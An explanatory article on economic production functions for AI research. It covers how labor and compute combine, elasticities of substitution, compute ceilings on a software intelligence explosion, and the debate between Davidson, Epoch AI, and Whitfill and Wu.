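# Production functions for AI research with labor and compute as inputs

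## What a production function for AI research is

A production function is a formula that gives how much output can be produced from given amounts of inputs. Economists first used these formulas for farms and factories, where land, machines and workers produce grain or steel, and later for research, where the output is new knowledge. In AI research, the inputs are thinking, done by people or AI systems, and computing power ("compute"). The output is better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less computation.

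Unlike a better plough, a better AI model can do part of the work of finding the next improvement, so the output of AI research is also an input to it. How far this feedback loop can run depends largely on how much extra cognitive labor adds to research progress when a laboratory's stock of chips grows slowly.

The equations come from growth economics and from AI forecasting. Charles Jones's 1995 paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* made the pace of discovery depend on the number of researchers and on how much they had already discovered. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added automation, with machines taking over work task by task, and derived conditions under which AI could make growth accelerate or even explode. Forecasters start from Tom Davidson's 2023 report on a compute-centric framework, an early formal model of how quickly AI might advance once it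 helps to build its successors. Most later forecasters use Charles Jones's equation, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The fullest recent treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), in which nine economists draw on both literatures.

### One laboratory and its inputs

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 identical chips. It uses 70,000 chips for experiments, such as training two small models to see which version of an algorithm learns faster. It uses another 20,000 to run AI systems that work as researchers, and the other 10,000 to train the model it will deploy. These uses are called experiment compute (E), inference compute (K) and training compute (T), respectively. Authors often write just "compute" for whichever one their model contains, which has caused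 a good deal of confusion.

Cognitive labor (L) is all the thinking that goes into research, counted in units of one human researcher. Suppose one AI researcher does the work of one person and occupies 10 chips. The 20,000 inference chips then run 2,000 AI researchers, and L is 3,000. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the general rule, which in the notation used here is

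L = H + A × K / c

where H is the number of human researchers, c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the start, and A is algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If A doubles, each AI researcher needs 5 chips, the same hardware runs 4,000 of them, and L rises to 5,000. The managers have hired nobody and bought nothing.

The rule generously assumes that an AI researcher can fully replace a human researcher and that a gain in training efficiency comes with an equal gain in the efficiency of running the trained model.

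Algorithmic efficiency is a source of labor in this rule, and it is also what the laboratory produces. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given capability. They estimate a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its basic training objective. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine capability (C), which is what the finished model can do.

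### Marginal products, elasticities and scale

Most models combine the labor and experiment compute in use at a given moment into research effort (R), an intermediate quantity that nobody observes directly. Research effort then leads to better algorithms. For example, under the rule R = √(L × E), a team with 100 researchers (L) and 100 racks of chips for experiments (E) has a research effort of 100.

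The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. A 101st researcher raises R from 100 to about 100.5, so the marginal product of labor is about 0.5. With 400 researchers sharing the same 100 racks, R is 200, and one more researcher adds only about 0.25.

An elasticity expresses the same responsiveness in percentages. It is the percentage change in output that follows a one percent change in one input, with the others held fixed. In the small team, one percent more researchers brings about half a percent more effort, whether the team has 100 researchers or 400. Elasticities have no units, which helps in a field where hardly anyone agrees on the units of progress. When a formula is a product of powers, the elasticity for each input is its exponent, here one half. The percentages hold only for small changes. Doubling the researchers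 raises effort by 41 percent rather than 50, since the square root of 2 is about 1.41.

Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same proportion. With 200 researchers and 200 racks, effort doubles to 200, which economists call constant returns. Real laboratories may do worse, since twice the people with twice the chips will sometimes chase the same idea in parallel. Cunningham and colleagues still assume constant returns. This doesn't limit the model, because R is an index that nobody observes, so they can let it double and count the duplicated work in the next step, from effort to discoveries. The elasticity of that step is the parallel exponent λ. If doubling effort yields only 1.5 times the pace of discovery, λ is about 0.58.

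The square-root rule is one case of the Cobb-Douglas function, which gives each input a fixed exponent. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this function to AI research, with new knowledge as the output, computing machinery as the capital and researchers as the labor. It includes both inputs for the traditional reason that capital produces nothing until labor employs it. This is a fair description of chips that run experiments, but chips that run AI systems that do research supply labor, so labor can be bought as hardware as well as hired.

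### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily a laboratory can swap one input for another while keeping output the same. It is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when the price of labor rises one percent relative to the price of compute. If salaries rise 10 percent relative to the price of chips, a laboratory with σ = 0.5 uses about 5 percent more compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2 uses about 21 percent more.

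Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from this kind of shift by comparing how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their estimate is either far above 1 or close to zero, depending on how they count compute.

Economists usually write σ into a formula called the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

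R = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here E and L stand for multiples of their starting values, so that R begins at 1. The compute weight α is the elasticity of research effort to compute at that starting point. The exponent ρ carries the same information as σ on a different scale; a σ of 0.5, for example, is a ρ of −1. Some authors report one and some the other, and a reader who takes a ρ of −0.5 for a σ of −0.5 will be badly misled, since no sensible σ is negative. (A ρ of −0.5 is a σ of two thirds.)

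Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table gives research effort after labor rises tenfold and experiment compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| σ | ρ | Relation between labor and compute | Research effort after a tenfold rise in labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Perfect complements | 1.00 |
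| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 3.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | 4.33 |
| ∞ | 1 | Perfect substitutes | 5.50 |

The extra researchers can still raise effort when labor and compute are complements. At σ = 0.5, they raise it by 82 percent. But a negative ρ makes the labor term shrink towards zero as labor grows, so the fixed compute sets a ceiling on effort.

Whether σ is above or below 1 for AI research is disputed, and Whitfill and Wu give the intuition on each side. Researchers can replace some experiments with more thinking, by choosing better ideas, designing tests more carefully and trying things at small scale before using many chips. But ideas about how to train models eventually need a test on real hardware, however much thought goes into them. Both points are clearly true of research today. σ depends on how much more researchers can learn from a given stock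 of chips through careful design before the gains run out, and intuition is a poor guide to that.

### Today's effort and tomorrow's inputs

The production function described so far is static. It gives the research effort that labor and chips produce at a single moment, and σ is one of its parameters. How that effort changes later research is a separate, dynamic question. Research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the lab starts the next year with more labor.

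Cunningham and colleagues show this distinction in their diagrams. Plain arrows represent relations that hold at an instant, and triangles mark where a flow, such as this month's improvements, accumulates into a stock, such as all the algorithms the laboratory now has. Whitfill and Wu use the distinction to make estimation easier. In their model, a company plans over years how much to spend on training, running models and total research effort, and at each moment it picks the cheapest mix of staff and chips that delivers the planned effort. They can estimate σ from the choice of mix alone, without considering the long-range planning.

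Suppose better algorithms give a laboratory more AI researchers and, with its chips unchanged, research effort rises by 20 percent. The static function gives only that 20 percent figure. Whether progress speeds up also depends on how much effort the next doubling of algorithmic efficiency needs. If it needs 30 percent more total effort than the last one, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, it will take about 8 percent longer, so progress slows down even though effort rose. If it needs only 10 percent more, it will take about 8 percent less time. If this speedup continues with each doubling, the laboratory has what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labor or physical compute.

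Some people treat a σ above 1 as proof of an explosion and a σ below 1 as ruling one out, but σ alone can't settle the question because it doesn't describe change over time. The answer depends on both equations together. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ above 1 is not enough, because the number of AI researchers still has to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements. A σ below 1 nearly rules out an explosion, because effort then has a ceiling, and the pace can rise without limit only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

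### Why nearly free labor is the test

Until recently, a laboratory could not raise its research labor much faster than it could hire. AI researchers loosen that limit, and they let labor grow much faster than the compute for experiments. If the imagined laboratory's algorithmic efficiency doubles ten times with no new chips, its 2,000 AI researchers become about two million, but it still has 70,000 experiment chips. It goes from 23 experiment chips per researcher to about 29 researchers per chip. Tadepalli aptly likens efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, though this population needs no more chips as it grows. Labor is "nearly free" in the sense that each unit of thinking takes fewer and fewer chips, but an AI researcher still occupies chips that could have run experiments.

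Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples yearly. If those efficiency gains apply to running models as well as training them, a laboratory whose chips grow at the global rate could multiply its number of AI researchers by ten each year while its experiment compute grew only 3.3-fold, even without moving any chips from experiments to inference. Many models nevertheless hold the number of chips fixed. Tadepalli justifies this by arguing that the intelligence explosion people worry about would happen too quickly for new chips to be a likely part of the feedback loop.

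The rival formulas give noticeably different results only when inputs change a lot. With equal weights and compute held fixed, a laboratory that adds 10 percent to its labor raises research effort by 4.8 or 4.9 percent whether σ is 0.5, 1 or 2, a difference no manager could detect. With ten times the labor, research effort is multiplied by 1.82 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.33 if σ is 2, and the gap widens as labor grows further. The disagreement about AI research is therefore mostly about conditions that no laboratory has yet reached.

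Some company figures suggest movement towards it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic claimed full autonomy in none of the areas it measured. OpenAI wrote in a July 2026 launch post, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1 percent or less. Both numbers are self-reported, and neither is an elasticity. A laboratory can hand a quarter of its work to AI and gain a great deal or very little, depending on what its people do with the time saved.

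In the one close look outsiders have had, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that most of the speed-up was due to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

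By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Anthropic figures in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But the agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, approve or decide, so human attention was a complement to AI labor. The rule L = H + A × K / c, which adds AI researchers to human ones, leaves out this dependence and counts a waiting agent as a researcher at work.

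## What fixed compute allows when labor is nearly free

According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, the available chips could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. How much this would speed up research without more chips for experiments depends on how the production function combines labor and compute.

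### Four ways to combine labor and compute

As before, E and L are multiples of today's values, and α is the compute weight.

If labor and compute are perfect substitutes, research effort is R = αE + (1 − α)L. An hour of thinking always substitutes for the same amount of experimenting, however much thinking the laboratory has already done. With E fixed, the compute term is constant, so effort grows roughly in proportion to labor once labor is large. The formula also implies that a laboratory with no chips has positive research effort, which is hard to defend in a field that depends on experiments.

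Under Cobb-Douglas, research effort is R = E^α × L^(1−α), where E is compute and L is labor. If compute is fixed, each doubling of labor multiplies effort by the same factor, however much labor there already is. Effort is zero without chips, but even a tiny number of chips can support any level of effort if there is enough labor. With equal weights (α = 1/2), a laboratory that lost 99 percent of its chips could restore its previous effort with 100 times as many researchers.

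With a negative ρ, the CES formula has the ceiling already mentioned, however much labor the laboratory adds.

Under fixed proportions (the Leontief function), research effort is R = min(E, L), the smaller of compute and labor. If every researcher needs exactly one rack of chips, a laboratory with 100 racks gains nothing from a 101st researcher. In a laboratory with 150 racks and 100 researchers, a third of the racks sit idle, so hiring can raise effort by up to half, after which it adds nothing. Writing both inputs as multiples of today's values assumes that neither is idle now.

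The table shows results for fixed E and equal weights. Ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency would raise labor about a thousandfold.

| Formula | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 1,000,000 | Labor without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 500 | 500,000 | No ceiling; effort grows in proportion to labor |
| Cobb-Douglas | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling; effort grows as the square root of labor |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
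| Fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling takes a few lines to derive. Setting E to 1 in the CES formula leaves

R = [α + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.2 it is 1 today, 0.25 once labor has grown a thousandfold and 0.06 after a millionfold rise. The labor term fades away, and the bracket falls from 1 towards α. The outer exponent is negative too, so a falling bracket means rising effort, and R approaches

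α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling α^(1/ρ) is 0.5^(−5), or 32. It is proportional to E, so doubling a laboratory's experiment chips raises it to 64. Similarly, a laboratory with unlimited chips and a fixed staff has a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ).

The labor that takes effort halfway to the ceiling comes from setting R to half of α^(1/ρ) and solving for L:

L = [(1 − α) / (α × (2^(−ρ) − 1))]^(−1/ρ)

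| ρ | σ | Ceiling on effort (α = 0.5) | Labor needed to get halfway, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | About 280 billion |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | About 14,000 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 17 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 (already there) |

Knowing that labor and compute are complements is not enough to determine how far extra labor can raise research output when compute is fixed. At ρ = −0.1, output has a ceiling too high for any laboratory ever to come near, whereas at ρ = −1, today's laboratories already produce half of the maximum.

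Extra labor also loses most of its effect long before effort reaches the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, one percent more labor adds 0.5 percent to effort today, 0.28 percent after a tenfold rise in labor and 0.06 percent after a thousandfold rise. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, the elasticities around a feedback loop can fall as one input becomes scarce, so a self-sustaining acceleration can later die out.

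Tom Davidson made the ceiling central to the debate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note. He treats R as the pace of AI software progress, so a ceiling of 32 means progress at most 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how clever they become.

### The weight on compute matters as much as ρ

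The ceiling is α raised to a large power, so modest changes in α change it a lot. Davidson nevertheless calls α "less important" and sets it to 0.5 throughout.

One can estimate α from a laboratory's spending. A laboratory that spends well gets as much extra effort from its last dollar on chips as from its last dollar on staff, because otherwise it would shift money from one to the other. Its spending on each input is then proportional to that input's elasticity. Under constant returns the two elasticities add up to 1, so compute's share of the budget equals α.

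The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those figures give α = 0.59, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 14.

These inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending and progress, points out that the $1 billion was an accounting figure that spread the cost of research compute over several years. Assuming a two-year period, it estimates $2 billion for 2024 alone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research compute from the $3 billion it reported for training, so Epoch AI also gives a combined figure of $5 billion. The underlying documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

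The pay figure could also be too low. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 percent of total compensation at AI companies, the rest being mostly stock. If the $700 million is salary alone, total pay at that ratio was about $1.75 billion.

| Compute spending | Pay | α | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, as Davidson assumes | | 0.50 | 32 | 5.7 |
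| $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.59 | 14 | 3.8 |
| $2 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.74 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| $5 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.88 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| $1 billion | $1.75 billion | 0.36 | 157 | 13 |

With ρ held at −0.2, one company's accounts for one year give ceilings from 2 to 157. The $5 billion row overstates α because it includes the final training runs of released models, which are a different use of compute. But those runs probably don't account for most of the $5 billion. GPT-4.5's final run comes to about $1.2 billion using the top of each of Epoch AI's ranges for cluster size, duration and price.

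The lowest ceilings are hard to reconcile with what has happened since. If the ceiling were 1.4 or 1.9, the speed-up METR found at Anthropic would leave almost nothing more to gain. This is rough evidence, since Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing rapidly and benchmark scores don't measure research effort.

The budget method assumes that a laboratory can buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. If scarcity limits how many it can buy, the true elasticity of effort with respect to compute is higher than compute's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues count the split of laboratory spending between people, data, experiments and AI inference among the biggest unknowns that companies could resolve by publishing figures.

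α matters even where there is no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* keeps the Cobb-Douglas form but puts the elasticity of research to compute at about two thirds. A thousandfold rise in labor then multiplies effort by 10 rather than 32.

### The case that compute stops a software-driven acceleration

Epoch AI once modeled software progress with researchers as the only input, which amounts to setting α to zero. On that assumption it judged that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, was about as likely as not. Even then, in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it warned that leaving out experiments could overstate the case. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes further and treats the labor-only assumption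 as most likely wrong. Its argument has four premises:

1. Progress in AI software needs experiments as well as thinking, and the two are complements.
2. In a software-only acceleration the number of chips doesn't grow, because getting more of them takes physical work throughout the semiconductor supply chain.
3. Nobody has a good estimate of how strong the complementarity is in AI research, so estimates from the rest of the economy should guide expectations. In US manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval (2014) put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.7.
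4. At 0.7, a software-only acceleration fizzles out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

Epoch AI concludes that such an acceleration is unlikely by default, but adds that the evidence is poor and that σ in AI research could be 1 or more.

The evidence for complementarity is indirect. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each at a rate of about three- to fourfold a year. This is consistent with experiments driving progress, but a boom that attracted money for chips and talented people at the same time would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI also notes that software libraries and coding assistants have already automated much of the programming in research without causing explosive progress. It acknowledges that this is evidence about how research tasks fit together, not direct evidence about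 whether thinking can replace experiments.

Epoch AI doesn't show how it gets from 0.7 to "less than tenfold", and Davidson couldn't reproduce the figure. He rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a maximum speed about six times today's, which limits the pace of progress but not the total improvement. One way to reach Epoch AI's figure is to use the falling elasticity of research effort with respect to labor. Suppose that AI does all the research labor, so that labor grows in step with algorithmic efficiency, and that each one percent gain in efficiency raises the effort needed for the next gain by a third of a percent. Progress then speeds up only while one percent more labor adds more than a third of a percent to effort. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, that stops once efficiency has risen about 5.7-fold. The acceleration lasts longer if difficulty rises more slowly, and never begins if each gain raises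 the effort needed for the next by half a percent or more.

### Whether a factory estimate carries over

In the Forethought note, Davidson replies mostly to the third premise. He doubts that factory data can reveal much about σ in AI research and expects the true value to be closer to 1.

One reason is that the forecast extends far beyond the data. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Davidson calls "truly heroic". Formulas that nearly agree within the observed range can differ greatly outside it. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labor multiplies effort by 1.38 when ρ is −0.4 and by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas. Increasing labor a millionfold multiplies effort by 5.6 and 1,000, respectively. Economists chose the CES form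 for its mathematical convenience, and as far as Davidson knows, no one has tested it over such a range.

This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but it applies equally to any other constant σ, including the range Davidson prefers. Substitution could become easier or harder far from today's mix of labor and compute. Davidson cites longer-run studies, which tend to find higher values of σ, as a reason to expect it to become easier.

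Another objection is that factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers may also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. That exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 that the factory estimate implies for an unlimited supply of labor, even though the survey question assumed nothing beyond human ability. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may well overestimate what talent alone can do with a fixed number of chips.

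The formula can account for differences in skill without a change in σ. If a better researcher learns twice as much from each experiment, then skill multiplies compute as well as labor, and the ceiling on output rises with it. The limit is then how much the best possible researcher could learn from each chip, and nobody knows how far that is above what researchers learn now.

Davidson also argues that the formula misdescribes how discovery works. CES with complements is a "weakest link" model, in which one input that stops growing limits overall progress. But AI might improve by several routes, such as better experiment design, extrapolation from small tests, better software around existing models or new sources of training data. If one of them needs little compute, researchers will move to it. This argument holds only if that route can keep yielding progress as labor grows to thousands of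 times today's level, because a minor route would soon be exhausted.

### The argument from maximum speed

One of Davidson's more important arguments tests economists' estimates of ρ against the maximum speed of progress they imply. He has heard that these estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights means a maximum between 2 and 100 times today's speed. He asks how much faster AI software would improve if a laboratory suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers and the same chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every layer of the software and come up with much better ideas. Most of these options have no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, so he rejects any ρ below −0.3. He has milder doubts about a maximum below 30, which corresponds to ρ = −0.2, and settles on a ρ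 between −0.2 and 0.

That conversion depends on α, which is uncertain. A maximum speed of 10 means a ρ of −0.30 with equal weights, −0.23 with the reported OpenAI split and −0.06 if compute takes 88 percent of the budget. If stock pay brings α down to 0.36, the same maximum means a ρ of −0.44, and the manufacturing value of −0.4 passes the test, though it fails with the other three splits.

The conversion also assumes a parallel exponent of 1, so that twice the effort gives twice the pace. With an exponent of 0.58, a ceiling of 32 on effort corresponds to a ceiling of only about 7.5 on pace. A maximum pace of 30 would then require a ρ of about −0.12.

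Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, and some evidence supports one. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran small tests, and reported in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, a trillion researchers restricted to small experiments would miss many of the best ideas. A reply to the article's copy on the forum LessWrong disputes the finding. The team's own experiments covered only multi-query attention, a technique that makes models cheaper to run, and gave unclear results. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was already a large improvement at very small scale.

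The exact value of ρ matters once a laboratory's labor has grown a thousandfold, which is earlier than Davidson suggests. He thinks that, within his preferred range, the value makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. With equal weights, a tenfold rise in labor yields an effort of 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas. After a thousandfold rise, the figures are 10 and 32, and after a hundred-thousandfold rise they are 20 and 316.

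Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines one as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, this would require an average pace more than ten times today's. A maximum speed of 5.7 times today's rules it out. A maximum of 14 times permits it only if the laboratory averages about three quarters of top speed all year, while each new improvement becomes harder to find. Davidson isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the overall conclusion, and given these numbers the difference may be small.

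### Which input is already scarce

Every ceiling so far is a multiple of today's effort, so it depends on the assumption that laboratories are not already short of one input. A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, challenged this assumption with the example of a company that has all of today's chips and a single employee, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than an ordinary researcher. Using the same formula, Bob's company could conclude that billions of superintelligences would make it only about four times faster, but real laboratories are already far more than four times faster than Bob's company. Similarly, a company with ordinary staff whose only compute is one man with an abacus could underestimate how much computers would help.

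Davidson replied that the starting point matters and that today's is reasonable. Companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so both inputs must still be worth a lot at the margin. People in Bob's company would notice that another chip wasn't worth buying, and people in the abacus company would notice that another researcher would have nothing to do. The reply is reasonable, but it supports only a value of α well away from 0 and 1, and the spending table shows how wide a range that leaves. Another reader doubted that salaries were high enough to prove much, and suggested that companies pay for famous names partly to impress investors.

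The commenter's historical point is more damaging. Since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and human research labor by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them a severe bottleneck. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights today and a thousandfold increase in labor since 2012, one percent more researchers in 2012 would have raised research effort by only 0.01 percent. A sensible laboratory would then have spent 99 percent of its budget on chips, and a falling share since as chips became cheaper, which is very different from the actual history of AI spending.

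Part of that drift happened because chips became much cheaper relative to wages. But at σ = 0.7, for prices alone to raise compute per researcher by five orders of magnitude, the price of labor relative to compute would have to rise by about seven, which is probably far more than it did. Davidson called the objection "pretty compelling" against the simple formula and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

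The commenter then proposed a comparison closer to the present, with a company that has OpenAI's resources but is staffed by aliens whose brains run ten times slower and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company might be ten times slower than OpenAI. If so, a staff that was ten times faster and uniformly excellent should perhaps make OpenAI ten times faster, since it would be a strange coincidence for the returns to stop exactly at the level of its current staff. The CES formula does imply an asymmetry, however. At ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a tenth of the labor makes a laboratory four times slower, while ten times the labor makes it only 2.4 times faster.

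Davidson considered this the best argument against the formula, but not a conclusive one. A sceptic can insist that the aliens would have more chips than they could use. Davidson found that hard to believe, because even slow researchers could use spare chips to run an automated search over designs.

The commenter also suggested that a sceptic might replace CES with an asymmetric function in which more compute always helps, while labor multiplies the result only up to some cap. This keeps the low maximum speed without implying an absurd history, because over a wide range labor is never the bottleneck. Oddly, a laboratory that expanded its chips and staff together would eventually gain nothing from more staff. Davidson thought that was possible, if past some point nobody can design a better experiment and the smallest tests provide no information about the largest models. He also thought the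 sceptics' case would fit the historical record better if the second input were the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because that number has hardly grown.

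## Which compute is the input

When labor becomes nearly free, the input that stays scarce could be the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. There are at least three other candidates, and a conclusion that holds for one can fail for another, even when two authors agree on which chips a laboratory owns.

### Four meanings of "compute"

So far, E has meant *total research compute*, the quantity of chips or calculations for experiments of every size, regardless of how much compute a useful experiment needs.

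*Near-frontier experiments* are those close enough in size to the largest training run to teach something about it. Whitfill and Wu count them as

N = x × E / T

where T is the compute of the largest run and x is how many times smaller an experiment can be and still be informative. If research compute equals training compute, a laboratory can afford one full-size experiment, or 1,000 if runs a thousandth of the size are good enough. Better algorithms don't raise N, because they stretch the compute for experiments and the compute for the largest run in the same proportion.

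In the Forethought note, Davidson points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a fixed capability with the same chips. The input is then A × E, which grows as algorithms improve, even without new hardware.

*Inference compute* (K) runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli uses "compute" only in this sense, so his model contains no experiments. He finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of his simulations, but says the model can't show whether a shortage of experiment or training compute would prevent one. His σ, with a central value of 0.61, describes how easily one research task replaces another, and therefore how easily AI labor replaces human labor. His evidence on its value includes Whitfill and Wu's estimates, though they are about experiments.

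### One laboratory counted four ways

The laboratory described at the beginning has 2,000 AI researchers and uses 70,000 chips for experiments and 10,000 for the year's largest training run. Suppose an experiment counts as near-frontier if it uses one percent of that run's compute, or 100 chips for a year.

A year later, the laboratory has tripled its chips for experiments and for AI researchers, its largest run is five times as big, and algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The growth in chips and efficiency roughly matches the estimates already given. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

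The last column gives research effort under the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, when labor rises from 3,000 to 19,000 human and AI researchers.

| Meaning of "compute" | First year | Second year | Change | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research compute | 70,000 chips | 210,000 chips | × 3 | × 4.2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 700 | 420 | × 0.6 | × 1.5 |
| Experiments of fixed capability | 700 | 6,300 | × 9 | × 7.5 |
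| AI researchers on inference compute | 2,000 | 18,000 | × 9 | Counted as labor |

The laboratory has three times the chips and either nine times the experiments or 40 percent fewer.

The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run also depends on the size of its largest run. If it halves that run, it can do twice as many near-frontier experiments without buying more compute. This is strange for a measure of research capacity, but it makes sense if the purpose of an experiment is to find out what will work in the next big run.

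The count of fixed-capability experiments is probably too high, because it applies the same efficiency gain to models of every size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) has improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If small experiments become only 1.5 times as efficient, the laboratory can run 3,150 of them instead of 6,300.

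Suppose the laboratory buys no more chips, keeps its largest run the same size and doubles its algorithmic efficiency ten times. Its total research compute and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run don't change, so the CES ceiling doesn't change if either one is the compute input. But the laboratory can run about a thousand times as many experiments at a fixed level of capability, and if these are the input, the ceiling rises with them. Whether that rise is enough for progress to keep accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

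### Estimating σ from four companies

Whitfill and Wu produced the first estimates of σ for AI research itself, one using total research compute as the input and the other using near-frontier experiments. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list add up to 25.

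The method rests on the same assumption as the budget method for α, that a company's last dollar on chips adds as much effort as its last dollar on staff. In the CES formula, the marginal product of compute relative to that of labor is

[α / (1 − α)] × (E / H)^(−1/σ)

where H is the number of human researchers. The authors assume that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, so H is all the labor there is. Setting this expression equal to r/w, the price of compute over the price of labor, and taking logarithms gives

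ln(E / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

In the baseline equation, σ is the slope of log compute per researcher against the log price of labor relative to compute. Each company gets its own constant, so the slope comes from changes within companies, not from differences between them.

In the other version, a company buys near-frontier experiments, and each costs r × T / x. Putting N and this price into the same equation and rearranging gives

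ln(E / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

In practice the only new term is training compute. Whitfill and Wu still take σ from the coefficient on relative prices.

Finding the numbers was harder. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from sales and operations staff. Pay comes from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price per unit of calculation of the chips each company probably used. Training compute is the total used to train the models each company released in a year, as recorded by Epoch AI. There was almost no data on research compute, so the estimates apply the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute in OpenAI's reported 2024 spending to every company in every year.

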